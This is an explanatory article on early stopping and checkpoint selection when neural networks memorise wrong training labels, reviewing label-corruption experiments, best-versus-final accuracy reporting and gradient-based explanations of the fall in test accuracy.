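# Early stopping and final-epoch evaluation when neural networks memorise their training data

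## The training run, the checkpoints and what memorisation means

Early stopping means ending a neural network's training before it fits the training data as closely as it could, or going back to a version from before that point. Practitioners use it widely because it is simple and takes little compute. The argument for it is the common observation that a network trained for long enough can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones, and that its accuracy on new data may peak and then fall as it does so. In other networks, accuracy never falls. Whoever trains a network therefore has to decide which version to keep and which version's accuracy to report, usually without knowing in advance whether accuracy will fall.

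### The network and its layers

A neural network that sorts images into classes is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a very simple one on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The first layer turns an image's 784 pixel values into 512 numbers, the second turns those into 512 new numbers, and the last turns these into ten scores, one for each digit. The network predicts the digit with the highest score. It has 669,706 weights, of which only 5,130 are in the last layer.

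The 512 numbers that a layer produces for an image are that layer's representation of the image, also called its features. The last layer, called the readout, turns the representation into a class prediction. The readout can give wrong answers even when the classes are still easy to separate in the representation. Researchers check for this by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to one layer's representation. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) fitted probes to networks that had learned wrong labels. In nearly every network whose labels were partly wrong, a probe on at least one layer was more accurate on correctly labelled test images than the network itself.

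### What a run produces

Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the labelled class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Accuracy is the share of images whose top-scoring class matches the label. Training can't maximise accuracy directly because a tiny change in a weight usually changes no predictions, so accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

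The epoch with the lowest loss may not be the epoch with the highest accuracy. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few examples with very large losses raised the average loss while accuracy held steady or improved.

An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Baygorrea and Gomes trained for 200 epochs on 60,000 images, updating the weights after every 256 images, or about 235 times per epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, typically at the end of an epoch. A run like theirs can produce 200 checkpoints, each a different network, and someone has to choose one of them.

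Choosing and evaluating a checkpoint takes three separate sets of labelled data. The network learns its weights from the training set, the experimenter compares checkpoints on a validation set that plays no part in the weight updates, and the test set measures the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, says to leave the test set alone until every other choice has been made. Accuracy on a finite set of images fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so the highest of 200 test accuracies is partly luck, and no further data remain to expose the mistake. In the textbook's words, "if we overfit the test data, how would we ever know?" Practice is looser than this rule, and the textbook acknowledges that most of its own experiments have no true test set, so the accuracies it reports for them are really validation accuracies.

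### Two procedures called early stopping

Early stopping can refer to two practices. Halting means ending the run once the validation score stops improving, usually after a set number of epochs without improvement, called the patience. Post-hoc checkpoint selection means training for the full planned length, saving checkpoints along the way, and then choosing the one with the best validation score.

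Halting saves computing time, days of it for large models according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, but it can miss better checkpoints in the epochs that are never run. If validation accuracy would dip for thirty epochs and then climb to a new high, a run with a patience of 20 epochs would stop before reaching it. Halting therefore uses the validation score to determine how many checkpoints there are to rank, whereas post-hoc selection uses it only to rank them.

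Apicella and colleagues compared the two procedures by training every network to its full length, then using the recorded validation scores to work out where a patience of 20 epochs would have ended the run. In several settings, the criteria that did well under post-hoc selection did worse when they were also used to stop training. Advice about one procedure therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other. The two are identical only when the patience is as long as the whole run.

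The epoch at which training ends is also easy to confuse with the epoch whose checkpoint should be kept. With a patience of 20 and a last improvement at epoch 31, training ends at epoch 51, but the checkpoint to keep is the one from epoch 31. Saving the weights in memory at epoch 51 gives a network 20 epochs past the intended checkpoint.

### Best, peak test and final epochs

Arguments about early stopping often go wrong because people use one word for different epochs.

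- The best epoch is the one whose checkpoint scores highest on the validation set.
- The peak test epoch is the one with the highest accuracy on the test set. Only someone who looks at the test accuracy of every epoch can know it.
- The final epoch is the last epoch of a run whose length the experimenter fixed in advance, or which ended when training accuracy neared 100%.

Many papers call the peak test epoch "best", which readers can tell only from the definition. Baygorrea and Gomes, for example, define their best epoch as the first one with the highest test accuracy. Ketha and Ramaswamy plot a "best model test accuracy" for the network that early stopping would have kept, but the phrase doesn't make clear whether they chose the epoch using validation or test images.

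The peak is still useful as a yardstick. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, call the time of lowest test error an "oracle quantity" because it describes a run, but choosing a stopping time in practice would require validation data. Apicella and colleagues likewise use the peak only to measure how far the checkpoint chosen on validation data falls short of it. Test accuracy at that checkpoint can equal the peak but never exceed it, so a paper that reports the peak as if a validation set had found it overstates what a practitioner would get.

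The position of the peak means very little when the accuracy curve is flat. When Baygorrea and Gomes trained on correct labels, test accuracy peaked on average around epoch 109, but it was only 0.1 percentage points higher there than at epoch 200.

A report of final-epoch results also needs to state the epoch number. Baygorrea and Gomes trained for 200 epochs and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová for 1,500, while Ketha and Ramaswamy trained until training accuracy reached 99–100% or, failing that, until epoch 500. If accuracy is still changing, final-epoch results from runs of such different lengths do not measure the same thing.

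### Counting the wrong labels

Most experiments on this subject put wrong labels into the training set on purpose, because the experimenter then knows exactly which ones are wrong. The corruption degree, p, is the probability that the experimenter redraws a given training label at random. Under a common rule the new label comes from all K classes with equal chance, including the original class. A redrawn label then lands back where it started with probability 1/K, and the expected fraction of labels that really change is

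p − p/K.

With 10 classes, redrawing each label at random with probability p = 40% changes about 36% of the labels, because a tenth of the redraws return the original label. In a training set of 60,000 images, the experimenter redraws about 24,000 labels, of which about 2,400 stay the same and 21,600 become wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy use corruption degrees of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, which change 18%, 36%, 54%, 72% and 90% of labels. With two classes, half of all redraws leave the label unchanged.

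In most of their runs, Baygorrea and Gomes instead draw the new label only from the wrong classes, so a setting of 40% changes 40% of labels. A paper's "40% noise" can therefore mean that either 36% or 40% of labels change. This difference is small, but at p = 100% the two rules produce different tasks. Labels drawn from all ten classes contain no information about the images, and networks trained on them scored 10.1% on the test set, which is chance level. When labels were drawn only from the wrong classes, no image was labelled with its true digit, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%. Accuracy that far below chance shows that the networks had learned a good deal about the true classes.

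At p = 40% with 10 classes, 36% of the training labels are wrong, so a network that predicted the true class of every training image would have a training accuracy of 64%. If training accuracy rises above 64%, the network has fit some of the wrong labels. The test labels in these experiments stay correct, so a network that predicted the true class of every test image would have a test accuracy of 100%.

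### What memorisation is

Memorisation means fitting individual training examples that no pattern shared with other examples would predict. The clearest case is fitting a wrong label, such as a 7 labelled as a 2, because nothing about other pictures of a 7 would predict that label. Formal definitions are scarce, and Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) chose not to give one in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They instead took memorisation to be whatever networks do when they train on noise. Their typical example of a memoriser is k-nearest neighbours, which stores the training set and classifies a new example using the most similar stored ones.

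An experimenter who knows which labels are wrong can measure memorisation directly with the memorised fraction, which is the share of wrongly labelled training images for which the network predicts that wrong label. Ketha and Ramaswamy use "memorisation" more broadly, for near-perfect training accuracy together with poor accuracy on true labels. The narrower sense is more useful because it leaves open whether memorisation lowers test accuracy at all.

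In a typical run with wrong labels, such as Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment with 40% of labels changed, test accuracy rises fast and peaks at 96.5% around epoch 5. At that point the network predicts the true digit for about 96% of the wrongly labelled training images and the wrong label for at most 3%. Training accuracy is 59%, just under the 60% that a network could reach without agreeing with any wrong label. The network can then raise its training accuracy further only by fitting the wrong labels. The memorised fraction passes 10% at epoch 12, half at epoch 20 and 90% around epoch 45, while test accuracy falls to 66% by the end of the run. The network learns shared patterns first and individual exceptions afterwards, which matches what Arpit and colleagues found in 2017.

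Overfitting differs from memorisation, though the two terms are often used together. It is a widening gap between training and test performance, and it can be measured without knowing anything about individual examples. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the best predictive models often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents lower error on new data. With wrong labels in the training data, test accuracy can even exceed training accuracy, as it did by more than 35 points at epoch 5 of the run above.

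Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly. Baygorrea and Gomes use a threshold of 99.9% training accuracy. None of their main runs with wrong labels reached it in 200 epochs, even though the networks memorised 96–98% of those labels. Their networks with correct labels finished with 100% training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy, which had hardly fallen. In their mathematical analysis, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová use a stricter threshold, a squared loss of exactly zero, which requires more than classifying every training example according to its label.

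### Memorising without a fall

The simplest memoriser of all is 1-nearest-neighbour, which copies the label of the single most similar stored example. It makes no errors on its training set, and yet, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, under mild conditions its predictions approach the best possible as the data grow. (Those conditions have to include nearly noise-free labels, since the method passes a wrong label on to every new example that happens to lie closest to it.)

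Neural networks can also memorise wrong labels without becoming less accurate on new data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová built a training set of 7,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. It had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles, each randomly labelled cat or dog. Because these labels were random, a network could get all 1,400 right only by memorising them. The larger, deeper networks did so, and their error on 2,000 new cats and dogs was lowest after they had fitted every automobile and rose little afterwards. Smaller and shallower networks showed the familiar decline in accuracy on new images.

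Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network might fit them without disturbing the boundary between the two animals. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also ran the experiment with randomly labelled cats and dogs in place of the automobiles, and the larger networks behaved the same way.

They also separate their result from two better-known ones. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well, though an earlier checkpoint might have predicted better. In grokking, which happens on tasks with no wrong labels, test accuracy improves long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect, so early stopping with a short patience would end the run before the improvement.

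## Measuring how far test accuracy falls after the best epoch

A network that memorises its training data without harm and one that loses thirty points of test accuracy can look identical in the training log, since both end with training accuracy near 100%. Distinguishing them takes an experiment with known wrong labels, which requires little compute on a small scale. Baygorrea and Gomes's 200-epoch runs took under two minutes on average on one consumer graphics card.

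### Where the experiment comes from

The label-corruption protocol comes from a 2017 paper by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, which they republished in 2021 with a survey of newer work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. With probability p, they replaced each training label with one drawn at random from all the classes. They kept the network and all the training settings, including the learning rate, the same.

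On CIFAR-10, the networks fitted every training label at every level of label corruption. Even at p = 100%, where the labels were unrelated to the images, this took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

Test error at the end of these CIFAR-10 runs rose steadily with p, up to the 90% error of random guessing. These final errors don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better. The same year, Arpit and colleagues randomised 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and published accuracy throughout training. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the noise. The peak was also lower when more labels were wrong, so going back to the best checkpoint recovers only part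 of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

### Running it

1. Corrupt the training labels once, before training starts, and keep the true labels in a separate file. The wrong labels must stay the same in every epoch, because a label that changes each time gives the network nothing to memorise. Count how many labels really changed, and use one random seed for the corruption and another for the network's initial weights.
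2. Leave the test labels correct. Whether to corrupt the validation labels depends on whom the experiment imitates. Someone whose whole dataset contains errors will have errors in the validation set too.
3. Fix the number of epochs in advance, well past the expected peak, and switch off any automatic stopping.
4. Save checkpoints, closely spaced at the start. Baygorrea and Gomes measured accuracy after every epoch. They stored the network's full output scores every epoch up to epoch 30, every second epoch up to 100 and every fifth epoch after that.
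5. After each epoch, measure accuracy on the correctly labelled training images, on the corrupted ones against their false labels, on the same corrupted ones against their true labels, and on the test set.
6. For each run, subtract the final test accuracy from the highest one. Then average these differences over runs.

In symbols, if A(t) is test accuracy after epoch t and T is the final epoch, the fall is

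max A(t) − A(T),

with the maximum taken over all epochs. This is the fall from the peak test epoch. Replacing the maximum with A at the best epoch, the one that the validation set picks, gives what a practitioner would have gained by going back. That number can be negative.

Step 5 separates training accuracy on the correct labels from training accuracy on the wrong ones because overall training accuracy mixes the two. If a fraction r of the labels is wrong, overall training accuracy is (1 − r) × (accuracy on the correct labels) + r × (memorised fraction). The two parts have opposite effects on test accuracy. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, compared many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. A better fit to the correctly labelled images went with higher test accuracy, and a better fit to the wrongly labelled ones went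 with lower test accuracy.

Scoring the corrupted images against both their true and wrong labels follows Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. The two scores can add up to less than 100%, because a network can predict a third class. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs with 80% of labels wrong, the network predicted a third class for 36% of the corrupted images around epoch 16, but for only 3% by epoch 200.

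The memorised fraction also has a chance level, because a network that makes mistakes will sometimes predict an image's false label by accident. With 40% of labels flipped to the next digit (every affected 3 becomes a 4, and so on), the memorised fraction was 21.0% after one epoch. The chance level was 19.4%, the fraction expected if the network's predictions had not depended on which images were corrupted. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for this with (M − chance) / (1 − chance), where M is the memorised fraction. The corrected value here is about 2%, so the 21.0% is not evidence of fast memorisation.

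Predictions on individual images also change from epoch to epoch. In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2019) therefore count an image as memorised only when most of the network's recent predictions for it match the given label.

### What a small network loses on MNIST

Baygorrea and Gomes's study has the cleanest measurements of the fall in test accuracy. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. They used Adam, a common method for updating weights, with a constant learning rate and no measures against overfitting, and ran each noise level with ten seeds.

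| Wrong training labels | Peak test accuracy | Average peak epoch | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 12.0 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 30.8 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 52.0 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 66.3 |

The first column gives the percentage of labels that are actually wrong. Zhang and colleagues' rule sometimes returns the original label, so it would need corruption levels of about 22%, 44%, 67% and 89% to produce the same four percentages.

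The last column doesn't quite equal the difference between the accuracy columns. Baygorrea and Gomes computed the fall on 5,000 test images and the accuracies on all 10,000. The maximum accuracy over 200 epochs tends to be slightly higher by chance when measured on fewer images, which probably explains the discrepancy.

The network could reach 86% with four labels in five wrong because the true label is still the most common one for each digit. The wrong labels are spread evenly over nine classes, so each wrong class gets about 9% of the images of a given digit, while the true class keeps 20%. By epoch 200 the network no longer benefits from this, and test accuracy has dropped to roughly the share of correct training labels, or a few points above it.

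The size of the fall hardly depends on the training recipe. Averaged over the four noisy levels, test accuracy fell 40.3 points with Adam and 39.8 with stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler recipe. Every gradient-descent run fitted at least 99.9% of its training labels and no Adam run did, so the last few per cent of memorisation seem to matter little to the size of the fall. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits, the average fall was 35.7 points. However, all of these results come from one small architecture on two easy datasets, and some larger networks show no fall.

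### How small the gap is on clean data

With correct labels, MNIST accuracy falls by 0.2 points, or ten images out of 5,000. Even this is an overestimate. The peak can never be lower than the final epoch, so jitter alone makes a flat curve appear to fall. Picking the best epoch on half of the held-out images and measuring its advantage over the final epoch on the other half avoids this bias.

Zhang and colleagues saw no potential benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. They saw a possible benefit on ImageNet, but only when they turned off the other measures against overfitting, such as training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images.

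### "Best" and "last" in noisy-label benchmarks

Researchers who design training methods for noisy labels often report two test accuracies for each method. Usually, "best" is the highest test accuracy at any epoch and "last" is the test accuracy at the end of training. The difference between them is how far accuracy fell after the best epoch.

*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) reports the best and last test accuracy for plain cross-entropy training and five special methods. Lin, Liu and Zhou trained a 34-layer image network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives the results for plain training as best → last, in per cent.

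| Dataset and kind of noise | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 91.1 → 82.8 | 87.9 → 71.3 | 82.5 → 59.9 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 92.9 → 88.5 | 90.0 → 79.9 | 72.0 → 70.2 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 90.8 → 78.2 | 82.7 → 54.5 | 68.5 → 39.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 67.6 → 62.9 | 60.0 → 45.8 | 49.9 → 26.8 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 69.7 → 62.8 | 65.3 → 46.6 | 56.0 → 30.8 |
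| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 62.6 → 60.0 | 45.9 → 40.1 | 24.1 → 20.9 |

Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the classes, asymmetric noise changes labels to those of similar classes, and instance-dependent noise makes the error depend on the individual image. Lin and colleagues describe the new label under symmetric noise both as one of "the other" classes and as any of "all possible classes", so it isn't clear which of the two counting rules their percentages follow.

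A small gap can occur even when peak accuracy is low, so the gap can only be interpreted alongside the peak and final accuracies. Plain training on CIFAR-10 with 60% asymmetric noise loses only 1.8 points from a peak of just 72%. In the affected classes, wrong labels outnumber right ones, so the common pattern that a network learns first is already wrong. Similarly, on CIFAR-100 with 60% instance-dependent noise, accuracy falls three points from a peak of 24%.

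The choice between best and final accuracy can also reverse a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the six methods' best accuracies range from 86.3% to 89.3%, and their final accuracies from 71.2% to 88.7%. One of them, L2B, has the lowest best accuracy but the second-highest final accuracy, because its accuracy doesn't fall at all. Plain training is 1.7 points ahead of L2B at the peak and 15 points behind it at the end.

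I would trust neither ranking alone.

The five special methods also learn from 5,000 correctly labelled images. Someone who has those images could use them as a validation set to pick a checkpoint from plain training, and its accuracy would be close to plain training's "best" row.

Test accuracy at the last epoch alone can be unusually high or low. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) instead uses test accuracy averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs and over five repeated runs. This smooths out fluctuations, but the average is not the accuracy of any single checkpoint.

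### Labels that people got wrong

Real annotators don't make mistakes at random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which are versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators. Networks memorised the human errors more easily than synthetic errors with the same rates of confusion between classes, which the paper attributes to people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous or misleading pictures. Lin and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. At 40% noise, test accuracy under plain training falls by 28 points when errors depend on the picture and by 17 when they are symmetric.

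Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two kinds of image network, both pretrained on ImageNet, on the human labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Wrong labels made up 9.0%, 17.2% or 40.2% of the labels in three versions of CIFAR-10N, and 40.2% in CIFAR-100N. They trained for 40 epochs, well past the peak in test accuracy, and kept checkpoints at epochs 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. By the end the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels.

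In one network trained on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the change was visible even without the true labels. The network disagreed with 39.5% of a sample of its training labels after two epochs and with 0.6% after 40 epochs. In that sample, 39.4% of the labels were wrong.

Li and colleagues then removed the training images that their method flagged as mislabelled and trained again from the start. Final test accuracy rose in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with human or synthetic label noise, by 11.5 points on average. Removing equally many random images changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. These figures compare the final epochs of two runs, so they estimate how much the wrong labels lower final accuracy, not how far accuracy falls from its peak.

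Outside such benchmarks, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the memorised fraction can't be measured. As a substitute, Forouzesh and colleagues give a small batch of images random labels, train a copy of the network on that batch for one step, and record how much the loss on the batch drops. Using a copy leaves the real network's training unaffected. Across networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, the average drop over the run had a correlation of 0.88 with the memorised fraction.

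### What spoils the measurement

In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs with 40% wrong labels, memorisation was only beginning at epoch 12, so a 12-epoch run would have missed nearly all of the fall in test accuracy. Memorisation takes longer with noisier labels. The memorised fraction reached 90% around epoch 72 with 80% wrong labels, compared with epoch 45 with 40%. On Fashion-MNIST with 80% wrong labels, only one run in ten reached 90% within 200 epochs, so the final accuracy in the others may not have settled. Li and colleagues' pretrained networks, however, needed only 40 epochs. The memorised fraction is therefore a better guide than the number of epochs to whether a run is long enough. If it is still climbing, the fall is probably unfinished.

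Test accuracy can peak and fall within a few epochs, so widely spaced checkpoints can miss the peak. With 80% of labels wrong, accuracy on MNIST peaked around epoch 3 and then dropped quickly. One stopping rule that Baygorrea and Gomes tested ended 1.1 points below the peak. With settings that made it stop about one and two epochs later, it ended 3.0 and 5.6 points below. Saving a checkpoint only every fifth epoch would therefore record too low a peak and too small a fall.

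One run is enough to show a fall of 30 points, because final accuracy in Baygorrea and Gomes's runs varied by about one point between seeds. One run is not enough to establish a difference of a point or two. *Step-E* (2025), a paper on cleaning noisy data during training, reports single-seed results on the mildest version of CIFAR-10N: 83.9% with the noisy labels, 85.3% with the paper's method and 85.9% with correct labels. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of nearly 0.4 points, and a single seed cannot show how much variation a different initialisation or data order would add.

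Using several seeds helps only if the fall is measured in each run before averaging. Runs peak at different epochs, so averaging the accuracy curves first flattens the peak and understates the fall. Varying the label corruption and the initial weights separately also helps. Baygorrea and Gomes tied the two seeds together in their main runs, and added nine runs that combined each of three sets of wrong labels with each of three initialisations.

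When the learning rate is cut during training, test accuracy tends to peak just after the cut, and how far it then falls depends on how many epochs remain. Lin and colleagues divided the rate by ten at epochs 60 and 80, and Song and colleagues cut theirs halfway and three-quarters of the way through training. Large updates make it hard for a network to fit individual exceptions. After the rate drops, test accuracy usually jumps within an epoch or two, and then the network starts fitting the wrong labels much faster. A best epoch of 61 in a run with a cut at epoch 60 may therefore be due more to the schedule than to the data.

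A researcher can check whether a cut in the learning rate caused the peak by moving the cut, or repeating the run at a constant rate, and seeing whether the peak moves too. Baygorrea and Gomes's early peaks came at a constant rate, so a cut can't have caused them. Test accuracy fell by an average of 40.3 points after the peak in those runs, and by 38.3 points when they lowered the rate smoothly.

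## Why test accuracy can fall while training accuracy rises to one

Training minimises only the loss on the training set, so training accuracy can keep rising while test accuracy falls. Test accuracy often climbs high first and then loses much of that gain, and the usual explanation has three parts. A network learns the patterns that many examples share before it learns individual exceptions. Once it has fitted the examples that follow those patterns, they contribute little to the weight updates, and the examples it can only memorise dominate. The weight changes that fit wrong labels then also alter the network's predictions for new inputs.

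Researchers have proved versions of all this in simple models. But some other networks fit the exceptions first, and some fit wrong labels without making their other predictions worse.

### Why random labels cancel out at the start

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, explained the early phase by splitting the gradient, which is the list of numbers that tells training how the loss would change with each weight. Write N_c(x) for the score that the network gives class c on image x. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, Z(x). Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the labelled class's probability, so for an image with label y

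loss = −N_y(x) + log Z(x).

Only the first term of the loss contains the label, so the gradient also has a label-dependent part and a label-independent part. During gradient descent, the label-dependent part raises the score of the labelled class, while the label-independent part lowers scores and has the largest effect on high ones.

The readout shows what each part does. Take the weight that connects feature j to class c. Let φ_j(x) be the value of that feature for image x and m_j its average over the training set. When labels and predictions are spread evenly over the classes, the two parts are

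label-dependent part = −average of [label is c] × (φ_j(x) − m_j),

label-independent part = +average of P(c | x) × (φ_j(x) − m_j),

where [label is c] equals 1 or 0 and P(c | x) is the probability that the network gives class c. A freshly initialised network gives every class about the same probability. P(c | x) is then nearly constant, and the average deviation of a feature from its own average is zero, so the label-independent part almost vanishes for all images.

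The label-dependent part vanishes only for the randomly labelled examples. In one of their main experiments, Stephenson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels redrawn at random, so each class label was attached to about 250 correctly labelled images and about 250 random ones. Suppose a feature varies by about one unit from image to image and is, on average, half a unit higher for real members of the class. The 250 correct images then have an average deviation of 0.5. The 250 random images come from all classes, so their average deviates only by chance, by about 1/√250, or 0.06. With ten times as much data, this chance deviation would shrink to about 0.02, while the deviation of the correct images would remain 0.5.

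Stephenson and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gradient while training a 16-layer image network. Early on, the label-dependent part was much larger for correctly labelled images than for relabelled ones, while the label-independent part was about equal for both. Before the network fitted the random labels, it assigned many of the relabelled images to their true class.

How well the wrong labels cancel depends on how the experimenter draws them. If the draw excludes the true class, the images wrongly labelled "cat" include every class except cats, and their average deviation is −1/(K − 1) times that of real cats. With ten classes, this pushes the network in the wrong direction, one ninth as strongly as correct labels push it in the right one. When every label is wrong, only the wrong push remains, which is how Baygorrea and Gomes's networks could score 0.5% on MNIST. Errors that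 always turn one class into another don't cancel at all, because the mislabelled images share features.

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) prove that the same early phase occurs in a network with one hidden layer trained on the squared difference between output and label. Their inputs form tight clusters. All members of a cluster have the same true label, but a limited fraction of the given labels in each cluster is wrong. After a number of steps that depends on the clusters and not on the number of examples, the network predicts the true label for every input near a cluster centre, including the training examples whose given label is wrong. The network width that the proof requires doesn't depend on the number of examples either.

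The same behaviour appeared on MNIST in a network with 4.8 million weights. When half of the labels were corrupted and training stopped after a few passes through the data, the network's accuracy on the training images was still around 100%, measured against the true labels.

### Networks that fit the wrong labels first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order, with accuracy on wrong training answers rising before accuracy on correct ones. They trained two-layer networks on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained half of all possible sums, and a chosen share of its answers was wrong. The order was the same with four ways of updating the weights and in both small and large networks, and the gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong.

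Liu and Lu trained on the full batch, so each epoch was a single update on the whole training set. They explain the reversal by how much the loss drops per example. At the start, the gradients of the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples partly oppose each other, but one update still lowers the loss on both groups. When the mislabelled group is small, its total drop is divided among few examples, so the loss on each can fall more than the loss on a correctly labelled example. They argue that with small batches, the push towards any particular wrong label changes from update to update, so the effect should weaken or disappear.

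Full-batch training can't be the whole reason, because Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak's proof is also about full-batch gradient descent, and there the network fits the correct labels first. The task itself probably matters more. Stephenson and colleagues' argument depends on members of a class sharing some feature that a random network already detects. Pictures of a 7 share such a feature, but sums that leave remainder 7 do not, because knowing one of the two numbers gives no information about the remainder. An untrained network therefore detects about as little pattern in the correct answers as in the wrong ones, so it does not learn the correct ones first.

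Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, where the evidence is much weaker. They trained a three-layer network and measured accuracy on each group after one and two updates.

| Wrong labels | Update | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on wrong labels expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.5% | 46.3% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.8% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
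| 20% | 2 | 5.7% | 48.1% | 5.8% |

The last column is not in the paper's table. I calculated it from the correct-label accuracy, assuming that the wrong labels come evenly from the nine other digits, as they do in the arithmetic task. A network that is right on 2.9% of images predicts a wrong digit on the other 97.1%, and by chance that digit matches the wrong label in a ninth of those cases, or 10.8% of all images. The measured values are within about half a percentage point of chance, so the MNIST network had memorised essentially nothing when its predictions seemed to favour the wrong labels. After one update, it was worse than random guessing on the true digits.

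This objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic result, because a chance match among 113 possible answers happens less than 1% of the time. Despite their wrong labels, the arithmetic runs also showed grokking, the late rise in test accuracy, so a checkpoint from the first epochs would have been useless.

### What drives the updates after the network has learned the pattern

For each image, the gradient of cross-entropy contains the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. The closer the prediction is to the label, the less the image changes the weights.

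Suppose that 64 of 100 training images from ten classes have correct labels and 36 have wrong ones. At the start, the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, so each image pushes up the score of its labelled class with strength 0.9. The correct labels contribute 57.6 in total and the wrong ones 32.4, most of which cancels. Once the network has learned the pattern and gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on every image, each correct label pushes with strength 0.05, or 3.2 in total. Each wrong label still pushes with strength 0.99, because the network gives the labelled class almost no probability. The wrong labels therefore contribute almost 36 in total, eleven times as much as the correct labels.

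These pushes still cancel on features that many images share, but nothing cancels them on the peculiarities of a single image. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* proves that this is enough to produce the whole sequence in a linear classifier. The inputs form two wide clouds of points whose centres lie two units apart, with slightly fewer input dimensions than examples, and each label has a fixed probability of being redrawn. At first, gradient descent moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, and it becomes more accurate on the true classes of the mislabelled points. Meanwhile, correctly labelled points contribute less to the gradient and mislabelled points contribute more. Later updates are perpendicular to the line between the two centres, and there are enough dimensions for the classifier to end up fitting every wrong label.

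The same paper comes close to testing this explanation in a deep network. It adds a term to the loss that compares each prediction with a target computed from the network's own earlier predictions. This term keeps correctly labelled images contributing to the gradient after the network has fitted them, and it counteracts the gradient from wrong labels. A 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped memorised the wrong labels under plain cross-entropy. With the extra term, it didn't memorise them and continued to learn from the correct labels. Because the term has both effects at once, the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

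### Why fitting noise takes large changes to the weights

Wrong labels also take longer to fit because the weights have to move further. Suppose two images are a distance ε apart and one has a wrong label, so the network must give outputs at least δ apart to fit both. The weights limit how steeply the output can change between the images. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that a randomly initialised one-hidden-layer network must move its weights by at least a constant times δ/ε to fit even one such pair, so halving ε doubles this lower bound.

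The early, accurate solution lies much closer to the initial weights. In their proof, its distance grows at most with the square root of the number of clusters, plus a term that is small when the clusters are tight. They also trained a small image network on 3,000 MNIST images and found that the more labels they corrupted, the further the weights moved.

Distance alone doesn't identify memorisation, however, because a richer set of real patterns also takes the weights further from their start.

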